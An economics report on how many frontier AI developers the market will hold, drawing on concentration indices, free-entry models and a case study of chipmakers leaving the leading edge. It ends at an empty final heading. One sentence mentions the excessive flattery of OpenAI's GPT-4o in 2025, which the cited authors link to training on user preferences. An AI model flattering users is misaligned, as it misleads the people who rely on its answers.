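# How many frontier AI leaders to expect: comparisons with chipmaking, airliners, nuclear weapons, space launch and other strategic technologies

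## What counts as an AI leader, and how past industries are used to forecast the number

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models and whose models match or nearly match the most capable of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples in 2026, and several others come close. Training such models is expensive, and economists, investors and officials disagree about how many organisations will still be doing it in five or ten years. The number matters for prices, competition law and regulation, since a government would supervise two companies differently from twenty.

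The AI industry hasn't matured yet, so forecasters estimate how many leaders it will have by comparing it with older industries that also needed heavy spending and scarce skill, such as chipmaking, airliners, rockets and nuclear weapons. Each comparison suggests a different number. Some of the disagreement also arises because people count different things as AI leaders, whichever comparison they use.

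### Counting the leaders

The definition excludes companies that build products on someone else's model and companies that make specialised systems for tasks such as predicting weather or protein structure. The phrase "at or very near the best" is harder to apply, because the number of leaders depends on how near to the best a company must be.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI will not end in monopoly, but they accept that only "three—maybe three and a half—players" work at the very top: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Later they list five top American firms, adding Meta. They also name Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen among the developers whose models would have been at the frontier had they come out six months earlier. The number of leaders therefore rises from three or four to at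 least six if a forecaster includes developers up to six months behind.

*The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from mid-2026, counts five credible developers in the United States and ten "at-scale labs" worldwide. The other five are four Chinese companies and Mistral in France. But the essay describes xAI's Grok 4.5 as short of a true frontier model and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as behind the leading edge, so a strict threshold would leave three American developers.

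A test for leadership can also include price. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of the 47 offer the lowest price for some given level of quality, up from two about three years earlier. A developer can pass that test with a cheap, middling model, so the eight are not all leaders in the sense used here.

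Counting leaders by computing power gives five. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, lists the developers that probably have the most: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip), Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain because both companies divide their chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI adds that the developers with the most chips don't necessarily have the best models.

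### Measuring concentration

A head count treats a giant and a straggler alike. Competition authorities therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which weights each firm by its size. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the firms' market shares, written as fractions of one, then

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. If one firm holds 70 per cent of the market and three others hold 10 per cent each, the HHI is 5,200 and the equivalent number is 1.9, although there are four firms.

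Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to AI in two ways. He first measures each developer's share of the 164 frontier models in Epoch AI's database in 2025 and reports an HHI of around 490, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. He then measures usage on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models, and gets 1,149 for 20 July 2026, equivalent to about 9 providers of equal size. The largest provider on OpenRouter held 19 per cent, and no other reached 16 per cent. Both scores are below 1,800, the level above which United States agencies call a market highly concentrated.

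Neither figure measures the number of leaders. The release figure gives every model the same weight, so a company that releases ten modest models counts for more than one that releases two excellent ones. The sample is also wider than its name suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and it is hard to see how 164 models could have met that test in a single year. Akimitsu does not specify which part of the database he used.

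The OpenRouter figure has a different fault, which is that it misses most people who use AI. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, points out that far more consumer traffic goes directly to services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao. OpenRouter's users are programmers who compare prices and favour cheap models. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone may download and run) drew about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, however, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Some of that gap arises because other companies can host an open-weight model and keep the payment.

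Revenue points to a much smaller number. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at $65 billion by the end of July. Every other dedicated model developer, a group that excludes Google and Meta, was below $1 billion in the latest figures. A market consisting of only OpenAI and Anthropic would have an HHI of about 5,280, equivalent to 1.9 equal firms. But the paper also cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. If that were the market and tiny sellers made all the remaining sales, the HHI would be only about 1,460, equivalent to roughly seven equal firms. The two results differ only because they define the market differently. The market shares are also rough, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms as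 revenue, while OpenAI counts only the portion it receives.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the HHI fell from 4,558 at the start of 2023 to 2,086 at the start of 2026, which would raise the equivalent number of firms from 2.2 to 4.8. OpenAI's share drops from 65 to 34 per cent. Du had prices but no sales volumes, and estimated the shares from proxies that he does not identify. The direction agrees with the OECD's growing count of developers, but the levels cannot be compared with Akimitsu's 1,149, and 4.8 is a poor basis for a forecast. An HHI of 2,086 is also highly concentrated under the agencies' current threshold, although Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, as it would have been under the 2010 threshold of 2,500.

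The capability threshold is the most useful of these measures for forecasting, provided that the forecaster states how far behind the leading developer others can be and still count. By this measure, three or four developers are now at the very front, and about ten are within reach of it. Two people who predict three and ten leaders for 2030 may therefore expect the same industry and differ only in the lag they allow.

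### The outside view

Arguing from past cases is formally called reference-class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the method in the 1970s, and Kahneman later called it the outside view. His favourite example was a team he had joined to write a school textbook in Israel. Its members expected to finish in about two years, but the book took eight. One member had recalled, when asked during the project, that around 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

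The method starts with a class of similar cases and the average outcome in that class. The forecaster then moves from the average towards an estimate built on the details of the case, but only as far as such estimates have proved accurate before:

corrected forecast = m + r × (x − m)

Here m is the class average, x is the forecaster's own estimate, and r runs from 0, if such estimates have been worthless, to 1, if they have been perfect. Suppose someone who has studied the AI industry closely expects eight leaders, and r is 0.3. The corrected forecast is 4.5 if the chosen class of past industries averages three firms, and 10.8 if it averages twelve. The less a forecaster can trust detailed analysis, the more the forecast depends on the choice of class, and nobody has a long record of predicting the structure of industries like this one.

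Philosophers call this difficulty the reference-class problem and have known about it since the nineteenth century. The logician John Venn asked how likely a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis was to live to sixty-one. Mortality tables for fifty-year-old Englishmen give one answer and tables for people with tuberculosis give another, and he belongs to both groups. Frontier AI also belongs to many groups, since it is a capital-intensive industry, a software industry, a branch of computing and a technology with military uses.

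Even a narrower class of industries gives a wide range. The markets below all supply the AI industry and require large investment before the first sale, but Akimitsu's figures for them, as of July 2026, run from one firm to seven.

| Market | Largest suppliers' share | HHI | Equivalent number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
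| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (top firm) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (one firm) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

### The industries that stayed crowded

The usual comparisons also suffer from selection bias. Large airliners come to mind because only two companies make them, and leading-edge chips because so few companies still can. Cases chosen because they have few producers can't show that expensive technologies generally end up with few producers.

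Airlines, electricity generation, steel and cars all need enormous capital, yet all have kept many firms. China Baowu, the largest steelmaker, produces about 7 per cent of the world's steel, and Toyota sells roughly 12 per cent of the world's new vehicles. An HHI can never exceed 10,000 times the largest firm's share, so steel scores at most 700, which gives an equivalent number of at least 14. Cars score at most 1,200, which gives an equivalent number of at least 8. Dozens of large companies also sell new medicines, although by most estimates each medicine costs more than a billion dollars to develop.

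These counterexamples also have limits. Many airlines exist worldwide, but a given route may have only one or two, and a power station serves only the grid it is connected to. Governments have rescued steelmakers and carmakers that competition would have closed, and most countries restrict foreign ownership of their airlines. Still, these crowded industries show that high capital cost alone does not limit an industry to a few firms. There must be another factor, such as sunk costs, which a company cannot recover when it leaves the industry.

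A better procedure would set the criterion for including an industry before looking at how many leaders each industry has. It could, for instance, include every industry in which a new generation of product costs over a billion dollars before the first sale. Airliners would qualify, but so would medicines and new car platforms, and the average number of leaders would rise well above two. Most arguments about AI instead use a single industry. One case can't provide a base rate, so these arguments are better read as analogies, each of which depends on a mechanism that may not operate in AI.

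Goldstein and Salib criticise antitrust scholars who use two popular analogies for AI. These scholars liken AI to railways because training a model is expensive and answering one more question with it is cheap, and to social media because more users supply more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib accept the resemblance but dispute the mechanisms. They argue that latecomers can train a nearly equal model for far less, and that developers now improve models largely through practice in purpose-built virtual environments, for which user data matters less. The history of railways cannot settle whether they are right, because their claims are about AI.

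### Seven comparisons

Seven comparisons recur in forecasts of the number of AI leaders, and five of them count firms. Leading-edge chipmaking suggests one to three leaders, because the rising cost of each new generation of factory left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel in contention. Large airliners suggest two lasting leaders, because Boeing and Airbus have divided that market since the late 1990s. Cloud computing suggests three or four big companies, followed by smaller ones. Space launch suggests that one firm can pull far ahead while its rivals stay in business, as SpaceX did with reusable rockets. Mainframe computers suggest that the leaders may change even if their number does not, since IBM's hold on computing weakened once customers could buy smaller computers.

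The other two comparisons are counts of states. Nuclear weapons, which nine countries have, suggest that governments will decide who may hold a dangerous technology. National supercomputers suggest that governments will pay to be near the front even when the commercial return doesn't justify the expense.

The number of leading firms cannot be inferred from the number of leading states. In Akimitsu's 2025 sample, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, a concentration equivalent to about two and a half equal-sized countries but 20 equal-sized developers. One government may host several leading companies, or may have none and buy access from abroad. Two surviving companies could supply nine governments, in which case the airliner and nuclear forecasts would both be right. The position in mid-2026 is closer to the reverse, with many companies under few governments.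 Of the ten at-scale developers in *The Warring States Period*, all but Mistral are American or Chinese.

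## How costs and market size limit the number of firms

The comparisons with chips, airliners and cloud computing all assume that a developer must eventually earn back what it spends. In the economics behind them, the number of firms depends on how much customers spend in total and how much each firm must spend before it sells anything. Writers on AI also use the older idea of natural monopoly, which describes a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than several firms could. Such a market can still have room for ten firms.

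### When one firm is cheapest

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than any two or more could. Economists define it by a property of costs called subadditivity. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then however two firms might divide the work,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

A high fixed cost alone does not always make one firm cheaper than two. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Suppose the factory costs $10 million and can make 100 million balls, and each ball costs another 10 cents to make. One firm can make 100 million balls for $20 million, while two firms with a factory each would pay $30 million to make the same number. If customers want 200 million balls, however, a single firm also needs two factories and pays $40 million, the same total as two firms.

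A trained AI model has no such capacity limit. A developer can serve twice as many people by copying the model onto more chips, without retraining it. If chips cost every developer the same, one developer can serve the market for less than two could because it pays for training only once, so costs are subadditive at any scale. The legal scholar Narechania (2022) argued similarly in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that the average computing cost of a query falls as queries accumulate. He also conceded that duplicating software wastes less than duplicating a power plant and an electric grid, because software costs less to develop.

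Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost matters only in relation to demand. They compare a speculative $1 billion cost for training GPT-5 with the $13 billion or more in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. This ratio matters for forecasting because it determines how many firms can cover their costs. It doesn't refute the claim about subadditivity, though, since a second training run duplicates the first however large the market is.

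### How many firms can cover their costs

The economist John Sutton set out the standard calculation in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Customers spend a fixed total S on the product, so the price P equals S divided by the total quantity Q. N identical firms make the product at a cost of c per unit. As Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838, each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has applied the same model to AI.

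A firm selling qᵢ units earns S × qᵢ/Q − c × qᵢ. Selling one more unit brings in slightly less than the price, because it also lowers the price of the units the firm was already selling. The extra revenue works out at P × (1 − qᵢ/Q), and the firm expands until this equals c. Since each of N equal firms has a share of 1/N,

P × (1 − 1/N) = c, so (P − c)/P = 1/N

The price-cost margin, which is the part of the price left after paying for production, is therefore 1/N. Each firm has sales of S/N and keeps 1/N of them, which gives it S/N² before it pays its sunk cost F. Firms enter as long as S/N² is at least F. The number that can break even is therefore

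N = √(S/F)

rounded down to a whole firm. With customers spending $100 billion, the results are as follows.

| Sunk cost per firm | Firms | Sales per firm | Margin | Earnings before sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| $4 billion | 5 | $20 billion | 20% | $4 billion |
| $25 billion | 2 | $50 billion | 50% | $25 billion |

In the $1 billion case, an eleventh firm would cut each firm's earnings to about $0.83 billion, less than the $1 billion cost of entering, so it stays out. The formula has a square root because a new firm takes sales from the others and also lowers their margin. A market four times as large supports only twice as many firms. S and F must cover the same period. If a model stays competitive for a year, F is the cost of developing one year's model and S is one year's spending. The formula doesn't work for a single firm, because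 a monopolist whose customers spend S at any price could raise the price without limit.

The ten firms in the first row together spend $10 billion on development that one firm could have done for $1 billion. Mankiw and Whinston, in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explain why free entry tends to bring in too many firms when products are alike. An entrant counts all its sales as a gain, even though it takes some of them from existing firms.

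The number of firms a market can hold also depends on how they compete, and fiercer price competition leaves room for fewer. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) reviews a wide range of models and finds that each firm's profit generally falls as the number of firms rises, but how fast it falls depends on how hard they compete on price. If two firms sell identical products and keep undercutting each other, the price drops to the cost of production and neither recovers its sunk cost, so only one firm has a reason to enter. If the firms instead colluded to keep margins at 50 per cent, a $100 billion market could hold 50 firms with sunk costs of $1 billion each.

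AI developers may compete harder than the Cournot model assumes. Korinek and Vipra (2024) noted in *Concentrating Intelligence* that, by many accounts, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. If that continued, fewer firms would survive than the table suggests.

The formula also describes a market once it has settled, which may take a long time. A company that has spent money it cannot recover (a sunk cost) will keep producing as long as its sales cover its running costs, even if entering the market was a mistake. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. An AI industry could similarly have more leaders for some years than it can support in the long run.

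### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

The calculation so far treats F as set by technology, like the price of a factory. But companies can also choose to spend more on research or advertising to win customers from each other, which economists call an endogenous sunk cost.

The reward for such spending grows with the market. Suppose a developer could spend an extra $1 billion on a better model and win another 2 per cent of the market, at a margin of 20 per cent. In a $100 billion market the improvement would earn $0.4 billion, less than it costs, but in a $400 billion market it would earn $1.6 billion. Every developer has the same incentive, so they all spend more, and F rises along with S. If the market grew from $100 billion to $400 billion while F stayed at $4 billion, the number of firms would double from five to ten, but if F also quadrupled to $16 billion, there would still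 be five.

Adding quality to the Cournot model shows what sets the number. Let buyers choose the product with the most quality per dollar, and let β be the percentage by which a firm's sunk cost rises when it improves quality by 1 per cent. If each firm improves its product until a further step no longer pays, and firms enter until they only break even, then

β = 2(N − 1)²/N

The number of firms in this equation does not depend on market size. Two firms survive if β is 1, four if it is 4.5, and ten if it is 16.2. Markets are therefore most concentrated when β is low, meaning that spending raises quality easily, because each firm can profitably outspend the others until few can afford to compete.

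Improving quality seems expensive in AI. Goldstein and Salib point out that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If doubling performance took a thousand times the sunk cost, β would be about 10 and the market would hold six or seven firms. But this estimate assumes that test performance is what customers pay for. A model that makes half as many mistakes may be worth far more than twice as much to a company that can then stop checking its work, and in that case β is lower and fewer firms survive.

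Sutton tested the theory in twenty food and drink markets across six countries. Advertising works like spending on quality in these markets, because it raises what buyers will pay for a brand. Where there was little advertising, concentration could fall to low levels as the market grew, but markets with heavy advertising stayed concentrated even in the largest countries. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though an AI model can lose its value within a year, unlike a frozen-food brand.

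### When buyers agree on quality

*Natural Oligopolies*, an earlier paper by Avner Shaked and Sutton (1983), reached a stronger result, which holds even if sunk costs are tiny. They considered products that differ only in quality and buyers who differ only in income. They took each firm's quality as given and ignored the money already spent to achieve it. If unit production costs rise slowly enough with quality, every buyer would choose the best product when all products sell at cost. Competition among the best few products then pushes their prices so low that nobody will buy a worse one at any price that covers its production cost. Only a limited number of firms can survive, and the limit depends on buyers' tastes and incomes. They call such a market a natural oligopoly.

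In their model, when production costs nothing, at most two firms can make sales if the richest buyer has less than four times the income of the poorest. At most three can if the ratio is below eight, and the threshold doubles for each additional firm. Adding customers within the same range of incomes doesn't raise the limit on firms. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (1987), also by Shaked and Sutton, extends the idea to research and advertising, where firms decide how much to spend on quality.

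The argument holds only if buyers agree on which product is better, and in AI they may not. Goldstein and Salib observe that some people prefer Claude's manner and others ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at mathematics and another at code. Customers who disagree can support several developers even if one is better on average.

Buyers who agree about quality may still not want to pay for it. Large models use more computing power per answer than small ones, so they would be more expensive even if every developer sold at cost. Someone sorting emails may therefore choose a small model, while a drug researcher chooses the best available. The OECD found eight developers that each offered the lowest price at some level of quality, which fits this pattern. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* shows that if buyers' willingness to pay varies enough, the number of firms does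 rise with the size of the market. But the extra firms need not be leaders. A market could have dozens of developers and only two or three at the top, where customers care most about quality and agree most about what it is.

Developers' spending must also keep improving the product. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, developers would have no reason to raise F as the market grew, and the number of firms would rise with the square root of customer spending.

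### Scale, scope and user data in AI

Korinek and Vipra apply much of this to AI. They divide a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost for each answer. This cost structure favours large developers. They also benefit from what Korinek and Vipra call economies of scope, because one model can correct prose, plan holidays, find errors in code and give health advice. A company making a separate model for each task would have to recover each training cost from a much smaller market.

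Korinek and Vipra conclude that as the cost of a leading model rises, the number of developers that a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast". Under the square-root formula, if sunk cost tripled in a year and customer spending stayed the same, the number of firms that could break even would fall by about 42 per cent. They add that the market is growing too and that it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

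That is more cautious than their earlier prediction, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of every rival. By November 2024, according to the revised paper, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. The economies of scale were real in 2023, but they did not stop other companies from paying the fixed cost.

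The revised paper adds that a lead could grow because a developer with better models can use them to write code and do research for its next model, and so may progress faster than its rivals. The Cournot formula assumes equal firms, so it would stop applying if one developer could reach a given quality much more cheaply than the rest. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback could eventually produce a monopoly, unless further progress becomes too difficult too quickly.

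User data could strengthen a leader in a similar way. Narechania argued that the first product in a market gets fresh and relevant data from its customers before any competitor does. This advantage comes from having customers, so a new company cannot get it just by spending money, as it can with research results.

Goldstein and Salib expect the effect to be weak, because models can now practise without users in virtual environments that engineers build. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Goldstein and Salib also argue that more user data helps less and less, and may eventually do harm. They cite the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, which they connect to training on users' preferences. They accept that user data could matter again if models learned physical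 trades, for instance by directing an electrician over video, although the developer might have to pay the electrician.

Korinek and Vipra accept that user data improves models but do not consider it the main source of better quality. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can help a lagging firm more than the leader if the value of data falls off quickly enough. They place more weight on habit, because people who are used to one chatbot may not bother to try another. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry*, a 2026 paper from the Mercatus Center, goes further and calls fears about data unjustified.

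The argument that user data does little to improve a model is persuasive for chatbots, because a user's approval is a poor guide to whether an answer was right. It is weaker for AI systems that carry out work. When a programmer keeps, edits or deletes a model's code, that choice is evidence of how well the model did a real task, which is close to the feedback reinforcement learning needs. None of these papers measures how much a million extra users improve a model, so the size of the effect is still a guess.

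### Payers who need no profit, and costs that change

The free-entry calculation assumes that every firm must earn back its sunk cost from customers, but some AI developers have had other sources of money. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models because it made its money from advertising and lost little by giving them away. xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Governments may also fund a developer that would otherwise lose money.

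Such a payer does not necessarily increase the number of firms. In the $100 billion market with a sunk cost of $25 billion, two firms just break even. If a government or a wealthy owner pays for a third, each firm's earnings before sunk cost fall from $25 billion to about $11 billion. One of the original firms may then decide not to finance its next product generation, leaving the other original firm and the new one. The number of firms rises permanently only if the outside money also covers the other firms' losses, or if the new firm serves customers they had neglected.

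The calculation also treats F as known, but new technology can change it. Railways had a large cost advantage in the late nineteenth century and lost much of it when lorries arrived, because hauliers did not have to lay track. Goldstein and Salib ask what would have happened if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, which is how fast Epoch AI researchers estimated the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling. After two years, a railway that had cost $25 billion would cost about $3 billion, and a $100 billion market that had supported two firms could support five. In AI, room for more firms would depend on customers still wanting a two-year-old level of quality, because the cost of the best model can rise while the cost of matching an older one falls.

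## The view that AI will narrow to one to three firms, as leading-edge chipmaking did

The number of companies making leading-edge chips, the most advanced of their day, has fallen from about two dozen at the start of this century to three. Each new generation of chips needed a more expensive factory than the last, and each time some manufacturers decided not to build one. Each generation of frontier AI model also costs more than the last, so some forecasters expect AI developers to drop out in the same way.

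Trevor Chow (2025), in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, argues for this view against investors who spread their money over several AI developers and may hope that each will find its own speciality, as trading firms have. Chow explains that trading firms can bar departing staff from joining a rival for as long as three years, and that rivals have little reason to outspend a firm already ahead on speed. He thinks AI developers lack both protections. California prohibits non-compete agreements, so ideas spread between companies, and better performance has come mostly from more computing power, which improves a model at many tasks at once. Programmers also switch models quickly. By his count, a model that reached the five most used on OpenRouter typically stayed there for only three weeks.

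If spending on computing decides who is ahead, the number of leaders depends on how many developers can keep raising money. Chow projects that by 2028 a frontier data centre would strain the finances of even the largest technology companies. If larger training runs keep producing better models, he expects only a few developers to survive. If progress slowed, he would expect several to prosper in separate niches. If it stopped, he would expect free models to erode developers' advantage and most of the profit to go to companies with popular products.

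### From about 25 manufacturers to three

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (Wong and Plummer, 2023) explains that these names are now only labels, and that Intel's 10 nm process was roughly equivalent to TSMC's and Samsung's 7 nm processes.

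Chow counts 26 manufacturers at 130 nm in the early 2000s and three at 7 nm in 2020. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put the starting number at 25 and found that all but three had stopped investing in new generations. The starting number is uncertain because Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundry Wars Begin* (2021) gives the consultancy IBS's count of 18 for 2001. The three that remained are not in dispute: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

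Many of the others stayed in the chip business. They kept their older factories and paid foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to produce their newer chips. An AI company that stops training frontier models can similarly build its products on another company's models.

Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Chow puts that cost at about $4 million in the late 1960s ($31 million in 2025 money) and $20 billion or more today. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the law predicts. Over the 25 years to 2017, the cost rose by about 11 per cent a year, doubling every six or seven years, and reached roughly $7 billion. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that developing the manufacturing process cost about as much again. The combined cost rose by about 13 per cent a year, while chip sales grew by about 5 per cent.

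That gap does not fully explain the exits. Under the square-root formula for free entry, costs and sales growing at those rates would reduce the number of firms that can break even from 25 to about 15 in fourteen years. Only four manufacturers actually remained at the leading edge after about that long. The formula assumes that firms are equal and that each generation is independent of the last, but a chipmaker's success in one generation affects its chances in the next.

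### How one generation pays for the next

A chipmaker develops a process, the sequence of steps that builds circuits on a silicon wafer, and equips a factory to run it. It commits the money years before it knows how well the process will work. In early production, many chips on each wafer are defective. Engineers raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by running wafers, finding defects and correcting their causes, so a factory with more orders can learn faster.

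Yield has a large effect on the cost of each working chip. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to process and holds 300 chips. Each working chip then costs $83 at a yield of 80 per cent and $167 at 40 per cent.

Customers want the manufacturer with the best yield, but they must choose one long before their chips are made. Designers work from a kit of technical data for one factory's process, and designing an advanced AI chip takes at least a year, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* warns that in a shortage, one manufacturer's logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data) cannot directly replace another's. Changing manufacturers means redoing much of the design. Customers therefore also care whether a manufacturer will still be at the leading edge in the next generation.

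The money from these customers pays for the next process and factory. TSMC has put roughly 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue into buildings and equipment since 2009, according to *Why Chipmaking Defies Old Antitrust Rules*, from the International Center for Law & Economics. A late manufacturer must pay the same development cost with fewer orders and a lower yield, which leaves it less money for its next attempt. A manufacturer that falls one generation behind can lose customers for years, according to the same paper.

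### Why GlobalFoundries gave up

GlobalFoundries, a foundry owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment company Mubadala, was the last large manufacturer to drop out of leading-edge chipmaking. In 2018 its most advanced factory, in Malta, New York, was running at full capacity, making 14 nm chips with a process licensed from Samsung. Sales had grown from $4.1 billion in 2013 to $6.2 billion in 2017, but its chief executive in those years never made it profitable (Shilov and Cutress, 2018, *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*). The company had taken over IBM's chip development teams and spent billions of dollars on its own 7 nm process. It had also begun installing extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns using light of very short wavelength.

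On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries (2018) announced that it was putting its 7 nm programme "on hold indefinitely". The programme's first customers had been due to complete their designs later that year. Gary Patton, the chief technology officer, insisted that technical problems were not the reason. But the timetable seems to have slipped, and AMD, a major customer, had already designed its first 7 nm product to be made by TSMC.

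The factory could start only 60,000 wafers a month. If a process costs $7 billion to develop and stays in production for four years, the development cost is about $2,400 per wafer at a factory of that size, but only about $800 for a rival with three times the capacity. More capacity and another generation or two would have required a further $10 billion to $15 billion from Mubadala, which had already spent well over $20 billion on the company in ten years and was unwilling to pay.

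GlobalFoundries also could not sell 7 nm chips for a few years and then stop. Shilov and Cutress point out that its customers would next have wanted 5 nm and then 3 nm, and that a foundry cannot expect a generation to succeed after announcing that it will be the last. The company therefore had to decide whether it could afford all the later generations too, and it left leading-edge chipmaking even though, by its own account, its 7 nm process worked.

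Patton gave Moore a similar explanation in *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"*. He said fewer customers wanted each new generation while research costs kept rising. AMD moved its 7 nm work to TSMC, as IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reported. The Taiwanese foundry UMC abandoned its 7 nm effort the same year.

GlobalFoundries still had a large market to serve. Patton expected about 75 per cent of the market to use processes of 12 nm or older even in 2022. The company turned to specialised chips for uses such as radio communication, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was still the world's fifth-largest foundry, with revenue of about $1.8 billion.

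### Three manufacturers, one main supplier

TSMC took 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC had 5.4 per cent. These shares give an HHI of about 5,350, the same concentration as a market of 1.9 equal firms. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share at 73 per cent, up from 65 per cent two years earlier.

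Chow wrote in 2025 that only TSMC was at the frontier. If being at the frontier means being able to make the most advanced chips, that is no longer right. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had devices from their 2 nm processes on sale in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights did not expect TSMC's first until the third quarter.

However, both early devices were the manufacturers' own products, Intel's Panther Lake computer processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor. A company can launch its own chip with a yield that outside customers would reject, and Counterpoint Research says better yield is Samsung's main target for its 2 nm process. Three companies can make leading-edge chips, but chip designers looking for a supplier usually choose TSMC, whose foundry revenue was about twelve times Samsung's.

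ICLE argues that such market shares don't show lasting dominance, because every generation gives rivals a new chance to lead. Intel's history partly supports this. Intel led the industry until its 10 nm process arrived in 2019, more than two years late, by which time TSMC was already shipping 7 nm chips, having started in 2018. But TSMC had already been close behind Intel, and no newcomer has reached the leading edge since. TSMC's rising share also suggests that new generations do little to draw its customers away. If AI follows the same pattern, the lead could change hands within a small group of firms, but outsiders couldn't join that group.

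### SMIC and Rapidus

Governments have tried to enlarge that group. Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined* describes SMIC as China's unofficial national champion. The United States has restricted sales of advanced equipment to SMIC, which works without EUV machines. According to the OECD, a factory needs those machines for processes of 5 nm and below. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2021 that the restrictions had stalled SMIC's 7 nm work. But by 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, about five years after TSMC first shipped that generation.

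SMIC's revenue is nevertheless close to that of Samsung's foundry business. Chinese customers have ordered steadily from it, mostly older kinds of chip, so government support and a protected home market have made SMIC a large company, though not a leader.

Rapidus, which a group of Japanese companies founded in 2022 with government backing, is attempting the harder task of entering directly at 2 nm. It is using technology from IBM and has aimed for volume production in 2027. It has no experience, customers or revenue from earlier generations of chips. If it still wins large outside orders, that would be evidence that a newcomer with enough public money can skip the generations that existing manufacturers worked through.

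Public money does not guarantee that a firm will keep competing, since Mubadala is itself a state investor. Governments also fund the leaders, and subsidies that every manufacturer receives do little to help the ones behind catch up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), part of the US Department of Commerce, surveyed chipmakers that planned more than $200 billion of projects in the United States by 2032, and on average they expected governments to provide 19 per cent of the funding.

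### Where AI differs from chipmaking

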